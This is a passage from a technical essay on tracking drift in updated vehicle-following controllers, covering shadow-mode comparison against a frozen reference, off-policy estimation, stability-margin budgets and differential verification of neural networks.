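A frozen suite contains only situations that somebody thought to include. Engineers can compare versions in real traffic with *shadow mode*, in which one policy drives while another receives the same live inputs and computes its own actions. The system records the second policy's actions but never carries them out. Anything new on the road, such as electric scooters, enters the comparison as soon as it appears. But because the second policy never controls the car, engineers can't tell from the log what its actions would have led to.

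### From testing candidates to watching for drift

Engineers normally use shadow mode to check a new version before release. Microsoft's guide *Shadow Testing* describes the method for online services. The team copies live traffic to the new version, sends users only the old version's responses, and compares both sets of responses. Diffy, a comparison tool created at Twitter, is based on the premise that two programs are equivalent if they respond similarly to a large and varied enough set of requests. That premise is reasonable for many online services because a response has little effect on the next request. It doesn't hold for controllers, because a controller's action helps determine the next state.

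Tesla is the best-known user of shadow mode in driving. It told California's Department of Motor Vehicles, in a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars tested autonomous technology this way during normal driving. According to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car* (2019), each car computed what Tesla's Autopilot software would have done and compared it with what the driver did. This comparison can't measure drift, because human drivers are not a fixed reference.

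*Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) describes a more elaborate method, in which a human or an earlier automated system drives the real car while the system under test drives a virtual car that receives the real sensor data. *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) tries this method in two simulated cases and one real one.

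Programs other than controllers can also run in shadow mode. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a real car drove at up to 15 km/h while the software that had scored the controller's driving during training ran in shadow mode. A safety team could keep an old scoring program running in the same way.

Published examples of shadow mode in factories and power systems are hard to find. For communications networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends running the network with the existing controller, and only recording the learned policy's proposals, until the policy's predicted risk is stable across traffic conditions and equipment failures.

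The manufacturer reverses the usual roles to reveal drift, running version 0 silently beside each live version for years. Suppose, as before, that the vehicle-following controller commands 0.05 m/s² for every meter by which the gap exceeds its target. In week 1, the live car holds a steady gap of 57.42 meters at highway speed, and version 0 silently commands 0.029 m/s² of braking. Its command grows to 0.73 m/s² by week 25 and 1.45 by week 50. Comparing adjacent versions would show a difference of 0.029 m/s² every week.

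The manufacturer can run both the candidate and version 0 in shadow mode while the deployed version controls the system. All three policies then receive the same states, so the distances between them obey the triangle inequality, and any violation points to a logging error. There seems to be no published account of a fleet that has run one fixed reference this way for years, so most of what follows is inference from related uses.

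### What to log

For each decision, the log needs the inputs, both actions, each policy's internal state, the timing and the size of the disagreement.

The inputs matter most because an engineer can use them to run any other version on the same states later. Version 0 doesn't have to run in the car if the manufacturer saves all of its inputs, since its actions have no effect. Running it in the car helps when there is too much sensor data to store or send.

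The log should contain the actions of both versions as well as the difference between them. A difference of 1.45 m/s² could mean that version 0 brakes while the live version holds its speed, or that version 0 holds its speed while the live version accelerates.

A controller's internal state, which is everything it stores from earlier steps, can become wrong in shadow mode. Many controllers add up past errors and correct for the total. Suppose version 0 also added 0.0005 m/s² of braking each second for every meter its gap was too short. When it runs in shadow mode while version 50 drives, its gap stays 29 meters too short because its braking never takes effect. After one minute, the accumulated error would add 0.87 m/s² of braking, and that amount would keep growing. Engineers can limit the problem by resetting the internal state at fixed intervals. Wang gave each virtual car a limited lifetime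 to deal with a similar problem, in which the virtual car gradually separates from the real one.

Two policies can choose different actions simply because they read their sensors at different moments. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and version 0 reads that vehicle's speed a tenth of a second late, the reading is off by 0.8 m/s. Huai and colleagues found that delays between software modules were enough to change whether simulated collisions occurred.

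Most fleets can't keep all their data, so their cars save it only when something triggers a recording. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists triggers such as accelerating when another vehicle cuts in, failing to avoid an obstacle ahead, and nearly hitting a vehicle during a lane change. These triggers are useful for finding dangerous moments but poor at detecting gradual drift. If a disagreement of 1.0 m/s² triggered recording, steady highway driving would produce no recordings until week 35. The cars should therefore also save a random sample of ordinary moments.

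The size of a disagreement doesn't show whether it is dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a cost predictor $\hat{C}$, which estimates how risky an action is in a given state. With the live version in place of the learned policy and the reference in place of the existing controller, its risk score becomes

$$\Delta_t=\hat{C}(x_t,u_t^{\text{live}})-\hat{C}(x_t,u_t^{\text{ref}})$$

A positive value means the predictor rates the live version's action as riskier than the reference version's. The manufacturer has to freeze the predictor too, because if it retrains the predictor on fleet data every month, a 1.0-second gap may come to count as normal.

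### The reference never gets to act

The week-50 log measures how the two policies differ in the states that version 50 reaches. It shows version 0 calling for braking at 1.45 m/s² without pause, which would stop a car in 20 seconds if carried out. But if version 0 were driving, it would soon leave those states, because it would brake for a few seconds, drop back and then follow at 58 meters.

Shadow mode compares the two versions only in situations the live version encounters, so a constant difference between them can appear to shrink. Suppose that since week 10 every live version has braked 2 m/s² less than version 0 when another car cuts in. In week 10, the fleet meets ten cut-ins per 1,000 km. By week 50, it meets only two, because it follows the car ahead so closely that other drivers rarely have room to cut in. Large disagreements per 1,000 km have fallen by 80%, and a reviewer might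 conclude that the controller is returning to its approved behavior. The reviewer should look separately at the number of cut-ins and the average disagreement per cut-in, which is still 2 m/s². If the live version avoids a situation completely, the log contains no examples of it, and the average can't be calculated.

The live version can also create situations in which the two policies agree. In the earlier hard-braking scenario, version 50 follows 3 meters too closely to stop in time and collides. Version 0, running in shadow mode, also commands full braking, so the log shows no disagreement in the seconds before the crash. Version 0 would have been following at 58 meters and would have stopped in time, but an investigator who looks only at those seconds could report that the approved version would have done the same thing as version 50. The important disagreement came in the uneventful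 minutes before, when the two versions' commands differed by 1.45 m/s².

Version 0 is also a less reliable reference in these states. The safety team reviewed a car that normally follows at 58 meters, and its tests may have included little driving at 29 meters. A disagreement between the versions at that distance could come from a weakness in version 0 that its own driving would never have exposed.

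The log also can't show how long a trip would have taken with version 0 in control. *WorkIng* (2026), a set of tests in highway work zones, compared two driving programs in a simulator. Their overall scores were nearly equal, but one completed more of the route by driving more aggressively, while the other broke proportionally fewer rules. This trade-off can't appear in a replay of recorded drives, because the recording fixes the car's progress.

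### How well do recorded states predict driving?

Researchers have long disagreed about how much open-loop tests reveal. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeated an earlier study in which open-loop tests had missed many of the failures that occurred when the same software drove in a simulator. The researchers used two steering networks, in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car with an 11-meter track. They added fog, blur and other disturbances to the car's camera images, which caused it to leave the road in half of the 36 test drives for each network. The open-loop test counted as failed if the average steering error was at least 2.5°.

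The two kinds of test agreed in 94% and 100% of cases in the simulator, and in 83% and 86% on the physical car. Agreement was this high because Stocco and colleagues measured the steering error only in the three seconds before the car left the road. When they averaged it over the whole drive, as the earlier study had, the open-loop test missed many of the failures. Errors in a shadow log should also be measured over short windows, since an average over hours of easy driving can hide a few bad seconds.

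The images in those three seconds came from the drive on which the tested network itself failed, so their result doesn't show that recordings of one driver can predict how another will drive. Similarly, a shadow log is better evidence about the live version, which produced the states, than about version 0.

The choice of open-loop score also matters. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for different driving programs. The distance between a program's planned path and the human driver's path had no significant correlation with its closed-loop score, and the program with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score among seven programs. An open-loop score that leaves out this distance and is based mainly on predicted collisions, road departures and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the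 closed-loop score across eight programs. The collision part alone had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. This is partly because the closed-loop score penalizes slow driving, so it isn't purely a measure of safety.

Successive versions of one controller have more in common than programs from different research groups. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report on Waymo's research, studied a family of models that shared one design and differed mainly in size and amount of training. Open-loop errors and closed-loop failures both fell steadily as training increased, and the report concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. This result is encouraging for weekly updates, but the researchers had first adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, whereas assertiveness drifts in the running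 example.

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving programs on 269 turns from three realistic simulators and found a large gap between results on recorded states and results when the programs drove. On recorded states, the four programs with open-loop results planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When six programs drove the turns themselves, they completed 36% on average, even though the passing rule was less strict. Inside junctions, one program's plans strayed more than a meter from the human path in 2–3% of moments on recorded states and in 12% when it was driving.

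Small differences in heading decided whether some turns succeeded. Rotating the car by 4° as it entered the junction made three programs fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Correcting the plans for heading errors, typically by less than 2°, made 36 of 71 failed turns succeed, while corrections of the same size in random directions fixed only 3. A 1° disagreement in a shadow log could therefore decide whether a turn at a junction succeeds, even if it would be harmless on a straight road.

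Gao and colleagues also found evidence that a teacher's answers are valuable in the states a policy reaches by itself. They trained one program with DAgger, in which a teacher supplies the right action in states the learner has reached. Leaving out those examples lowered the share of completed turns by 9 to 15 percentage points. A reference running in shadow mode produces the same kind of record, because it answers in states it would seldom reach if it were driving.

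Even closed-loop tests can miss a serious weakness if they involve little interaction with other traffic. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), a program with no cameras scored 32.2% on one simulator benchmark, compared with 36.4% for a similar program with cameras. The program without cameras competed well where it had little interaction with other traffic. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) advises researchers to support their claims with at least one test on real recordings and one in which other traffic reacts. A shadow log can supply only the test on real recordings.

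### Letting the reference drive

One remedy is to start a short simulation from a logged state and let version 0 control the car. If version 50 was following at 29 meters in that state, then under the simple rule above, version 0 would drop back about 10 meters in four seconds and about 28 meters in eight. A four-second simulation would therefore show only a third of the difference in following distance.

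Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested a version of this idea that needs only a sixth as many simulator interactions as closed-loop simulation. A driving program first plans four seconds ahead from a recorded moment. It then plans again from several nearby positions, using camera images generated in advance. Each later plan counts more the closer its starting position is to where the first plan ended. Across 83 driving programs, the combined score had a correlation of 0.89 with a closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for the best test that used only recorded states. But the closed-loop drives lasted just eight seconds, so the result provides little evidence about differences that take minutes to develop.

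Replaying a whole drive with version 0 in control avoids this limit but requires a model of how other road users would have reacted. *DriveE2E* (2025) replays the recorded movements of other vehicles, which are realistic but don't respond to the tested car. Suppose a recorded car followed 25 meters behind version 50. When version 0 drops back by 29 meters, the recorded car drives into it, a collision that no attentive driver would have caused. Simulated drivers can brake, but as *DriveE2E* notes, they may behave unrealistically. An engineer can check the simulator by replaying version 50 in it first. If the replay doesn't match what version 50 did on the road, the simulator isn't accurate enough to evaluate version 0.

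Small live trials need no model of traffic. The manufacturer could let version 0 drive on a random 5% of trips and compare the results with the other 95%. Suppose version 0 has one near-miss per 1,000 km and the live version has 1.2. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, as for the frozen suite, detecting the difference would take about 160,000 km of driving by version 0. If serious collisions happen once every 10 million km, detecting the same relative difference in their rate would take about 1.6 billion km. A trial is also hard to justify if version 0 has a known fault that a later update fixed.

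Choosing the trials carefully could reduce their number. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) combines existing logs with a limited number of selected tests. Its driving study used a simulator built on real traffic recordings, which avoids the danger of live trials but again requires modeling other drivers.

*Importance weighting* tries to answer the question from existing logs alone. It gives more weight to drives in which the live version happened to act as the reference would have. For a drive of $T$ steps, the weight is

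$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_0(u_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_k(u_t\mid x_t)}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the live version that chose the actions and $\pi_0$ is the reference. If drive $i$ has weight $w_i$ and score $R_i$, the estimated average score of the reference over $N$ drives is

$$\hat{J}(\pi_0)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iR_i$$

The formula needs no model of traffic. The probability of a drive depends on the policy's choices and on how the world responds to them, but the response probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel. For the estimate to be correct, the live version must sometimes take every action that the reference might take. If both versions always give a single command and the commands differ, every weight is zero and the log contains no usable drives.

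Random variation in the live version's actions solves that problem, but the weights quickly become too uneven. The number of equally weighted drives that would be as informative is roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{N}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$$

If the squared weight averages 1.01 per step and the steps are independent, the squared weight of a 500-step drive averages $1.01^{500}\approx 145$. At ten decisions a second, such a drive lasts 50 seconds. A log of 10,000 of these drives is then about as informative as 69 unweighted drives, because a few drives with huge weights dominate the estimate.

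An average squared weight of 1.01 per step requires two almost identical policies. If both add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² to their commands, the commands can differ by only 0.01 m/s² before the noise is added. Versions 0 and 1 already differ by 0.029 m/s², and over 500 steps their average squared weight is about $2\times10^{18}$. Importance weighting therefore can't measure a year of drift over whole drives, or even a week of it in this example. It works better over short periods. With an average of 1.01 per step, 10,000 five-second drives give about as much information as 6,100 unweighted ones.

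For the vehicle-following controller, simulations from logged states are probably the best routine remedy if they run for at least eight seconds. Live trials are most useful for checking whether the simulated drivers react like real ones.

### Has the policy changed, or the traffic?

Disagreement with the reference can change even when no version does. In the running example, the difference between two versions' commands is proportional to speed, because a 1.0-second difference in time gap is 29 meters at 29 m/s but 20 meters at 20 m/s. Suppose version 10 drives in July, when traffic moves at 29 m/s, and version 35 drives in January, when snow slows traffic to 20 m/s. In the shadow log, disagreement with version 0 rises from 0.29 to 0.70 m/s².

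An engineer can separate the two causes by running both versions on the inputs from both months. The table gives each version's disagreement with version 0, in m/s².

| | July inputs | January inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Version 10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Version 35 | 1.02 | 0.70 |

Each column holds the traffic fixed, so the difference between its rows comes only from the policy. On July inputs, disagreement rose by 0.73 m/s², much more than the rise of 0.41 in the original log, because slower winter traffic masked part of the change. Each row holds the policy fixed. If the manufacturer had stopped all updates in July, disagreement would have fallen from 0.29 to 0.20 because of the traffic alone, and a reviewer might have thought the controller was moving back toward version 0.

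The frozen suite is a useful check on this comparison because its scenarios never change and each version has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. The two sources can agree or conflict:

| Frozen suite, against version 0 | Shadow disagreement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Rising | The policy has changed in situations that the fleet often meets |
| Changed | Steady | The policy has changed mainly in situations that the fleet rarely meets, or a change in traffic hides it |
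| Unchanged | Rising | The policy has changed in situations missing from the suite, or traffic now brings out an old difference more often |
| Unchanged | Steady | Neither source shows a change |

The third row calls for the most work. The engineer can run an older version on the new inputs, as in the July and January comparison. If the older version disagrees with version 0 as much as the current version does, the traffic has changed. If it disagrees less, the policy has changed, and the inputs with the largest disagreements are good candidates for new scenarios in the suite.

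The live version affects the traffic around it, which leaves one ambiguity. When cut-ins fall from ten to two per 1,000 km, other drivers may have become more patient, or the car may have stopped leaving them room. Rerunning policies on logged inputs can't distinguish these explanations, since both produce the same inputs. Keeping a small group of cars on version 0 makes it possible to separate the two effects. If those cars meet eight cut-ins per 1,000 km, a change in the environment explains a drop of two, and the controller's closer following explains the other six. The comparison is fair only if the two groups drive on similar roads at similar times.

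### When the reference no longer fits the car

Version 0 may eventually be unable to read the inputs of a new car, for example if the manufacturer switches to a new radar in week 30. The simplest solution is to fit a few cars with both radars, so that version 0 can keep running on the old radar's signals. This works as long as the manufacturer can get the old radar, but it covers only the roads those cars use.

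The manufacturer could also write an adapter that translates the new radar's signals into the old format. To measure the adapter's error, the engineer uses the cars with both radars and runs version 0 twice, once on the old signals and once on the translated ones. Any difference comes from the translation. If the translated distance is 1 meter too long, version 0's command is 0.05 m/s² too high in every state. That error is larger than a week of drift, 0.029 m/s², so the adapter would be too crude to judge a single update. It would still be good enough to track long-term drift, which has reached 0.87 m/s² by week 30.

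Retraining version 0 for the new sensors is riskier, because it produces a new policy that the safety team has never reviewed. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a paper on fitting released driving models to new vehicles, reports that most methods for moving a model to a different set of cameras change how it is trained or need labeled data from the new vehicle. It also cites evidence that improvements in a model's score can reverse when the system that carries out its plans changes.

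If the car gets new brakes or a heavier body, version 0 can still compute a command and the log may look normal, but the command may no longer have the effect the safety team reviewed. If version 0 outputs an acceleration, the car's lower-level software can adjust the brakes to achieve it, but if it outputs a brake pressure, the same pressure might stop a heavier car several meters later. The engineer can't see this in the shadow log because the car never carries out version 0's commands, so she needs a simulation or a test track.

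If no adapter is accurate enough, the manufacturer has to choose a new reference. Before it retires the old equipment, it should run version 0 and the new reference on the same inputs and store the distance between them. Once the last car with the old radar is gone, nobody can make that measurement on the road.

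## When does a change in the controller mean a smaller safety margin?

The distances in the earlier sections are unsigned, so they don't show whether a change leaves more or less room for error. Control engineers measure one kind of room for error with the *stability margin*. For some systems, a theorem limits how much a change in the controller can reduce this margin, so an engineer can add up the largest possible losses over many updates.

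### What a stability margin measures

A feedback loop is *stable* if the effects of a disturbance die out. Its stability margin is how much something in the loop, such as the response time of the brakes, can change before those effects grow instead.

This can be calculated for the running example because its rule is simple: the car accelerates by 0.05 m/s² for every meter of excess gap. The target gap is the time gap multiplied by the car's own speed. Suppose the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed and the car is 10 meters too far back. Version 0 catches up, overshoots until it is 4.9 meters too close, and settles after a series of smaller swings. Version 50 overshoots by 7.0 meters because its target gap depends less on the car's own speed, so the swings are damped less.

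Delay makes the swings larger. Version 0 stays stable if its commands take effect up to 1.9 seconds late, but version 50 tolerates only 1.0 second. The fifty updates therefore cut this margin almost in half, by less than 0.02 seconds a week. (A production controller would also react to the closing speed, so its figures would differ.)

A stable loop can still be unsafe. Version 50 is stable, but its following distance is 3 meters too short for it to stop in the earlier hard-braking scenario.

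### A guarantee for linear systems

The control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe developed a margin that covers many kinds of change in a loop, not only delay, along with a theorem about how that margin shrinks. *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments* (Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, 2003) uses the theorem to define a *safe controller change* as one that leaves the real loop with a guaranteed stability margin.

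The theorem applies to *linear* systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output. A linear system responds to a steady oscillation with an oscillation of the same frequency, so a complex number can describe its response at each frequency $\omega$. The number's size gives the amplification, and its angle gives the shift in timing. Let $P$ be the *plant* (the physical system under control), $C_0$ the old controller, and $C_1$ the new one.

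The margin $\rho(P,C,\omega)$ is 1 divided by the largest factor by which the loop amplifies disturbances at frequency $\omega$, counting disturbances to both the measurements and the commands. For a controller with one measurement and one command, it is

$$\rho(P,C,\omega)=\frac{|1-PC|}{\sqrt{1+|P|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C|^2}}$$

If $PC=1$, a signal returns from a trip around the loop with the same size and timing, so it never dies out, and the margin is zero. If $P=1$ and $C=-1$, the controller directly opposes the disturbance, and the margin is 1, the largest possible value. An unstable loop has, by definition, a margin of zero at every frequency.

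The *chordal distance* $\kappa(C_0,C_1,\omega)$ measures how far apart the two controllers are at that frequency:

$$\kappa(C_0,C_1,\omega)=\frac{|C_1-C_0|}{\sqrt{1+|C_0|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C_1|^2}}$$

This distance is the length of the straight line between two complex numbers after they are projected onto a sphere of diameter 1. Changing a controller's amplification from 1 to 2 gives a distance of 0.32, but a change from 100 to 101 gives only 0.0001. Unlike the statistical distances between actions in the earlier sections, this distance is directly related to stability.

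If $[P,C_0]$, the loop formed by the plant and the old controller, is stable, and $\kappa$ is smaller than $\rho(P,C_0,\omega)$ at every frequency, the new loop is stable exactly when a further condition on the two controllers holds. In that case,

$$\rho(P,C_1,\omega)\ \ge\ \rho(P,C_0,\omega)-\kappa(C_0,C_1,\omega)$$

The further condition uses a *winding number*, which is the number of times the plot of $1+\overline{C_1}C_0$ over all frequencies circles zero, where the bar means the complex conjugate. The curve must never touch zero. The winding number plus the number of unstable internal modes in $C_0$, minus the number of unstable or borderline modes in $C_1$, must equal zero.

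The winding-number condition can detect an unstable loop when the distance alone does not. Suppose a new controller contains an internal signal that grows by itself but almost cancels out of the controller's response at every frequency. The distance from the old controller is then tiny, but the loop is unstable and the condition fails.

The *ν-gap* summarizes the comparison in one number, $\delta_\nu(C_0,C_1)$. It is the largest chordal distance over all frequencies if the winding-number condition holds, and 1 if it doesn't. Engineers often use the same metric to compare two plants. Similarly, $b_{P,C}$ is the smallest value of $\rho$ over all frequencies. The theorem then says that $b_{P,C_1}$ is at least $b_{P,C_0}$ minus the ν-gap. A slightly stronger version, which the slides *Iterative modeling & control design* apply to controller tuning, uses angles:

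$$\arcsin b_{P,C_1}\ge\arcsin b_{P,C_0}-\arcsin\delta_\nu(C_0,C_1)$$

### Fifteen small changes

Suppose a linear loop has a margin of 0.40, and the manufacturer updates its controller fifteen times. Each new version is at a distance of 0.02 from the one before, and the winding-number condition always holds. Applying the theorem to each update guarantees a margin of only

$$0.40-15\times 0.02=0.10$$

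If some of the changes canceled each other, the direct distance from the first controller to the last might be 0.12. Applying the theorem once to those two controllers guarantees a margin of $0.40-0.12=0.28$. Both guarantees are correct for the same loop, but the anchored comparison gives the more useful one. The version with angles improves the guarantees only slightly, to 0.11 and 0.29.

These figures are lower bounds, and the actual margin could be 0.35 or even 0.45. The distance has no sign, so the theorem's bound has to hold for the worst direction in which a controller could have changed.

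In the running example, the difference between the bound and the actual margin is large. The car's controller uses two measurements, the gap and its own speed, so the calculation needs the matrix versions of the formulas. With distances in meters, speeds in m/s and accelerations in m/s², version 0 has a smallest margin of 0.021, and each weekly update moves the controller a distance of about 0.001. The guarantee runs out at the 22nd update, when the actual margin is still 0.017. Comparing later versions directly with version 0 doesn't help, because every update shifts the controller in the same direction and nothing cancels. By week 50, the actual margin is 0.011, but the direct distance is 0.050, which is far too large for the theorem to guarantee any margin.

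An engineer who knows the plant well should therefore calculate the margin of each version directly. The theorem is most useful when the plant is partly unknown, or when someone has to set a limit before the next version exists. The units need to stay the same across versions, because changing them changes both the margins and the distances.

### Absolute and relative budgets

A team can limit the loss of margin per update or in total, and as an absolute amount or as a percentage. A percentage limit on each update sounds cautious but permits steady erosion. If each of 20 updates may remove up to 10% of the *current* margin, the share that can remain is

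$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

The table shows the smallest margin that three rules permit, starting from 0.40.

| Rule | After 5 updates | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each update may remove 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Each update may remove 10% of the current margin | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| All updates together may remove 10% of the original margin | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Under the absolute limit per update, the team knows from the start that the margin could be gone after 20 updates. The relative limit never reaches zero, but the loss it permits shrinks from 0.04 at the first update to 0.005 at the twentieth. A reviewer who sees only the latest update might think the process has become more careful, when the limit is smaller only because little margin remains.

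Only the total limit in the last row protects the original margin. A team could also set a fixed minimum, such as 0.30, and require every version to meet it. Either rule requires keeping a record of the original margin.

### Safe changes when the plant is partly unknown

Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson wanted to improve a controller without knowing the plant exactly. They start with a model $P_0$ of the plant, built from data recorded while the old controller was running. A new controller that works well on the model may destabilize the real plant, because the data cover the plant's behavior only under the old controller.

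The method allows for this error. Let $\varepsilon$ be a known limit on the modeling error, as a share of the model loop's margin, and let $\alpha$ be the largest share of that margin the engineer is willing to lose. Both can vary with frequency. If the new controller also stabilizes the model, and

$$\kappa(C_0,C_1,\omega)\le(\alpha-\varepsilon)\,\rho(P_0,C_0,\omega)$$

at every frequency, the real loop keeps a margin of at least

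$$\rho(P,C_1,\omega)\ge(1-\alpha)\,\rho(P_0,C_0,\omega)$$

The proof subtracts two losses from the margin. The modeling error can remove a share $\varepsilon$ and the new controller a share $\alpha-\varepsilon$, for a total permitted loss of $\alpha$. For example, if the model's margin is 0.40, $\varepsilon$ is 10% and $\alpha$ is 30%, the controller may move by up to 0.08, and the real loop keeps a margin of at least 0.28.

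If the controller the engineer wants is too far from the current one, the engineer blends the loop's present behavior with the desired behavior and finds an intermediate controller that produces the blend. The engineer installs this controller and repeats the procedure until the safety limit prevents further progress, then builds a new model from fresh data and continues.

In the 2003 simulation, Lecchini and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7 at every frequency, which allowed the loop to lose up to 70% of its margin. This was a limit they chose rather than a loss they measured. The simulated plant had four internal states, while the model had only two and was wrong mainly at high frequencies. The desired controller broke the safety limit at all but low frequencies. The intermediate controller had six internal states at first, but the researchers found a simpler one with two that still satisfied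 the limit. The theorem guaranteed the real loop at least 30% of the model loop's original margin.

Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson (2006), in *A model reference approach to safe controller changes*, give two more simulations, with permitted losses of 50% and 40%. In the first, they guaranteed only the stability margin, and a modeling error of almost 30% of the margin at high frequencies was acceptable. Performance on the real plant improved anyway. In the second, they also guaranteed that improvement, which required a model with an error of about 0.5% at those frequencies. Guaranteeing better performance therefore required a much more accurate model than guaranteeing only stability.

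The method can erode the safety margin if the engineer resets the baseline for the permitted loss after each new model. If each round can lose 70% of the current margin, two rounds could leave 9% of the original and three could leave less than 3%. Performance might improve in every round even as the margin shrinks, so the team would also have to record the first loop's margin and set a minimum.

Engineers can also test a proposed controller without building a full model. Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues (2009), in *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data*, describe experiments on the existing, stable loop that show whether it would remain stable with a new controller, before anyone installs it. The experiments cover only a limited range of frequencies, and a smaller change in the controller needs a smaller range. In an even simpler test, engineers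 apply a sudden, constant input and check the sign of the result. The wrong sign proves that the new loop would be unstable, but the right sign doesn't guarantee stability.

### Neural controllers and changing cars

A neural network is usually nonlinear, so its response to an oscillation can depend on the oscillation's size as well as its frequency. When it does, a single complex number can't describe the controller at each frequency, and the formulas for $\rho$ and $\kappa$ don't apply. Wafi (2026) makes this point about learned policies in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*. An engineer can sometimes replace the network with a linear approximation near a steady operating point, but the guarantee covers only the approximation.

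Such a guarantee might cover little. For example, Version B from the earlier comparison of distances matched the reference in ordinary driving but braked 4 m/s² less than it should in emergencies. Near steady highway driving, the linear approximations of the two controllers would be identical, so the chordal distance between them would be zero.

Some tests do apply to a fixed nonlinear policy. Wafi gives one that guarantees stability for any constant delay if a change in the policy's input changes its output by at most a known multiple of that change. But the test is strict and works only if the plant is stable without a controller. Vehicle following doesn't meet that condition, because a car that is slightly too fast keeps closing the gap until something slows it down.

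Other researchers build the test into training. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) presents a method that alternates between a learning step and a step that enforces robust stability. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) describes a check that a retrained controller passes only if a solver can find a mathematical certificate of its stability. If the requirement stays the same, fifty updates can't make the controller fall short of it, but they can remove any margin beyond it.

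Replacing a controller while the machine is running creates another problem, because switching between two controllers can destabilize a loop even if each is stable alone. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, prevent this with a budget for each update. Let $\gamma(\mathcal{F})$ be the largest factor by which the plant amplifies its inputs, and $\gamma(\mathcal{M})$ the same factor for the new controller's learned part. If the system's state has size $|x|$ at the moment of the switch, their rule requires

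$$\gamma(\mathcal{F})\,(\gamma(\mathcal{M})+1)\,|x|\le r$$

where $r$ is the budget for that update. With factors of 2 and 4 and a budget of 0.5, the state must be no more than 0.05 from its resting point. For most ways of measuring stability, the budgets must also shrink quickly enough to keep their combined effect finite over infinitely many updates.

In 50 simulated runs in which two robots passed through a narrow valley, this method cut the average cost by 35% compared with a controller trained once in advance. With sudden disturbances, it cut the cost by 40%. Saccani and colleagues leave errors in the plant model to future work. A manufacturer that installs weekly versions only while the car is parked mostly avoids the switching problem, but a controller that learns while driving does not.

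Changes in the plant, such as worn brakes or a heavy trailer, can also reduce the margin, even if the controller stays the same. For linear systems, the engineer can subtract the distance between the old and new plants from the same budget, because the theorem also applies to two plants and one controller. If the controller changes have left a guarantee of 0.28, and the plant then changes by a distance of 0.10, the guarantee falls to 0.18. This calculation compares two fixed plants and doesn't cover a plant that keeps changing while the loop runs.

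*Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas, 2026) presents a method for estimating the ν-gap between two plants from their inputs and outputs, without first modeling the unknown one. The method repeatedly adjusts the test signal toward the frequency where the plants differ most and checks the winding-number condition from the same data. In principle, an engineer could use it to compare a worn car with a new one, but it works only for linear systems with one input and one output.

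### What a proof about two neural networks can show

*Differential verification* is a way of proving how much the outputs of two neural networks can differ. It can replace some sampling of states, because a successful proof covers every input in a chosen region. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the old and new networks and $X$ is the region, the most useful property for a continuous command is *ε-equivalence*:

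$$\|f_0(x)-f_1(x)\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

Bounding each network's output separately gives a loose bound on the difference between them. Suppose version 0 computes its target gap as 2.00 times the car's speed and version 1 as 1.98 times the speed, for speeds from 0 to 40 m/s. The targets range from 0 to 80 meters for version 0 and from 0 to 79.2 meters for version 1, so the ranges alone allow a difference of up to 80 meters. Bounding the difference directly gives a maximum of $0.02\times40=0.8$ meters.

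*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that does this for whole networks. It starts with a region of inputs and a difference of zero, since both networks receive the same input. Layer by layer, it calculates a region containing every possible value in each network and another containing every possible difference between them. If all the differences in the final region are within the limit, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool splits the input region and tries again on the smaller parts until it finds a proof or a *counterexample* (an input on which the networks differ too much), or runs out of time.

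Speed has been the main obstacle. *ReluDiff* (2020), an early tool, had a time limit of 30 minutes per problem. *NeuroDiff* (2020) was more than 1,000 times faster than an improved version of ReluDiff on many tasks. Teuber and colleagues gave VeryDiff two minutes per problem on one core of an ordinary four-core computer. The table shows two of their tests, in which the second network was a copy of the first with some units removed.

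| Networks | Problems | Proved equivalent | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance: 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 units | 306 | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| Handwritten digits: 784 inputs, 2 hidden layers of 100 units | 701 | 352 | 62 | 287 |

The first result is encouraging for a small controller that receives a few numbers, such as distance and speed. The second shows that the problem quickly gets harder with more inputs, even though the test regions contained only limited changes to 100 images. The largest networks in the study had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and the researchers tested those on a narrower property about a single output.

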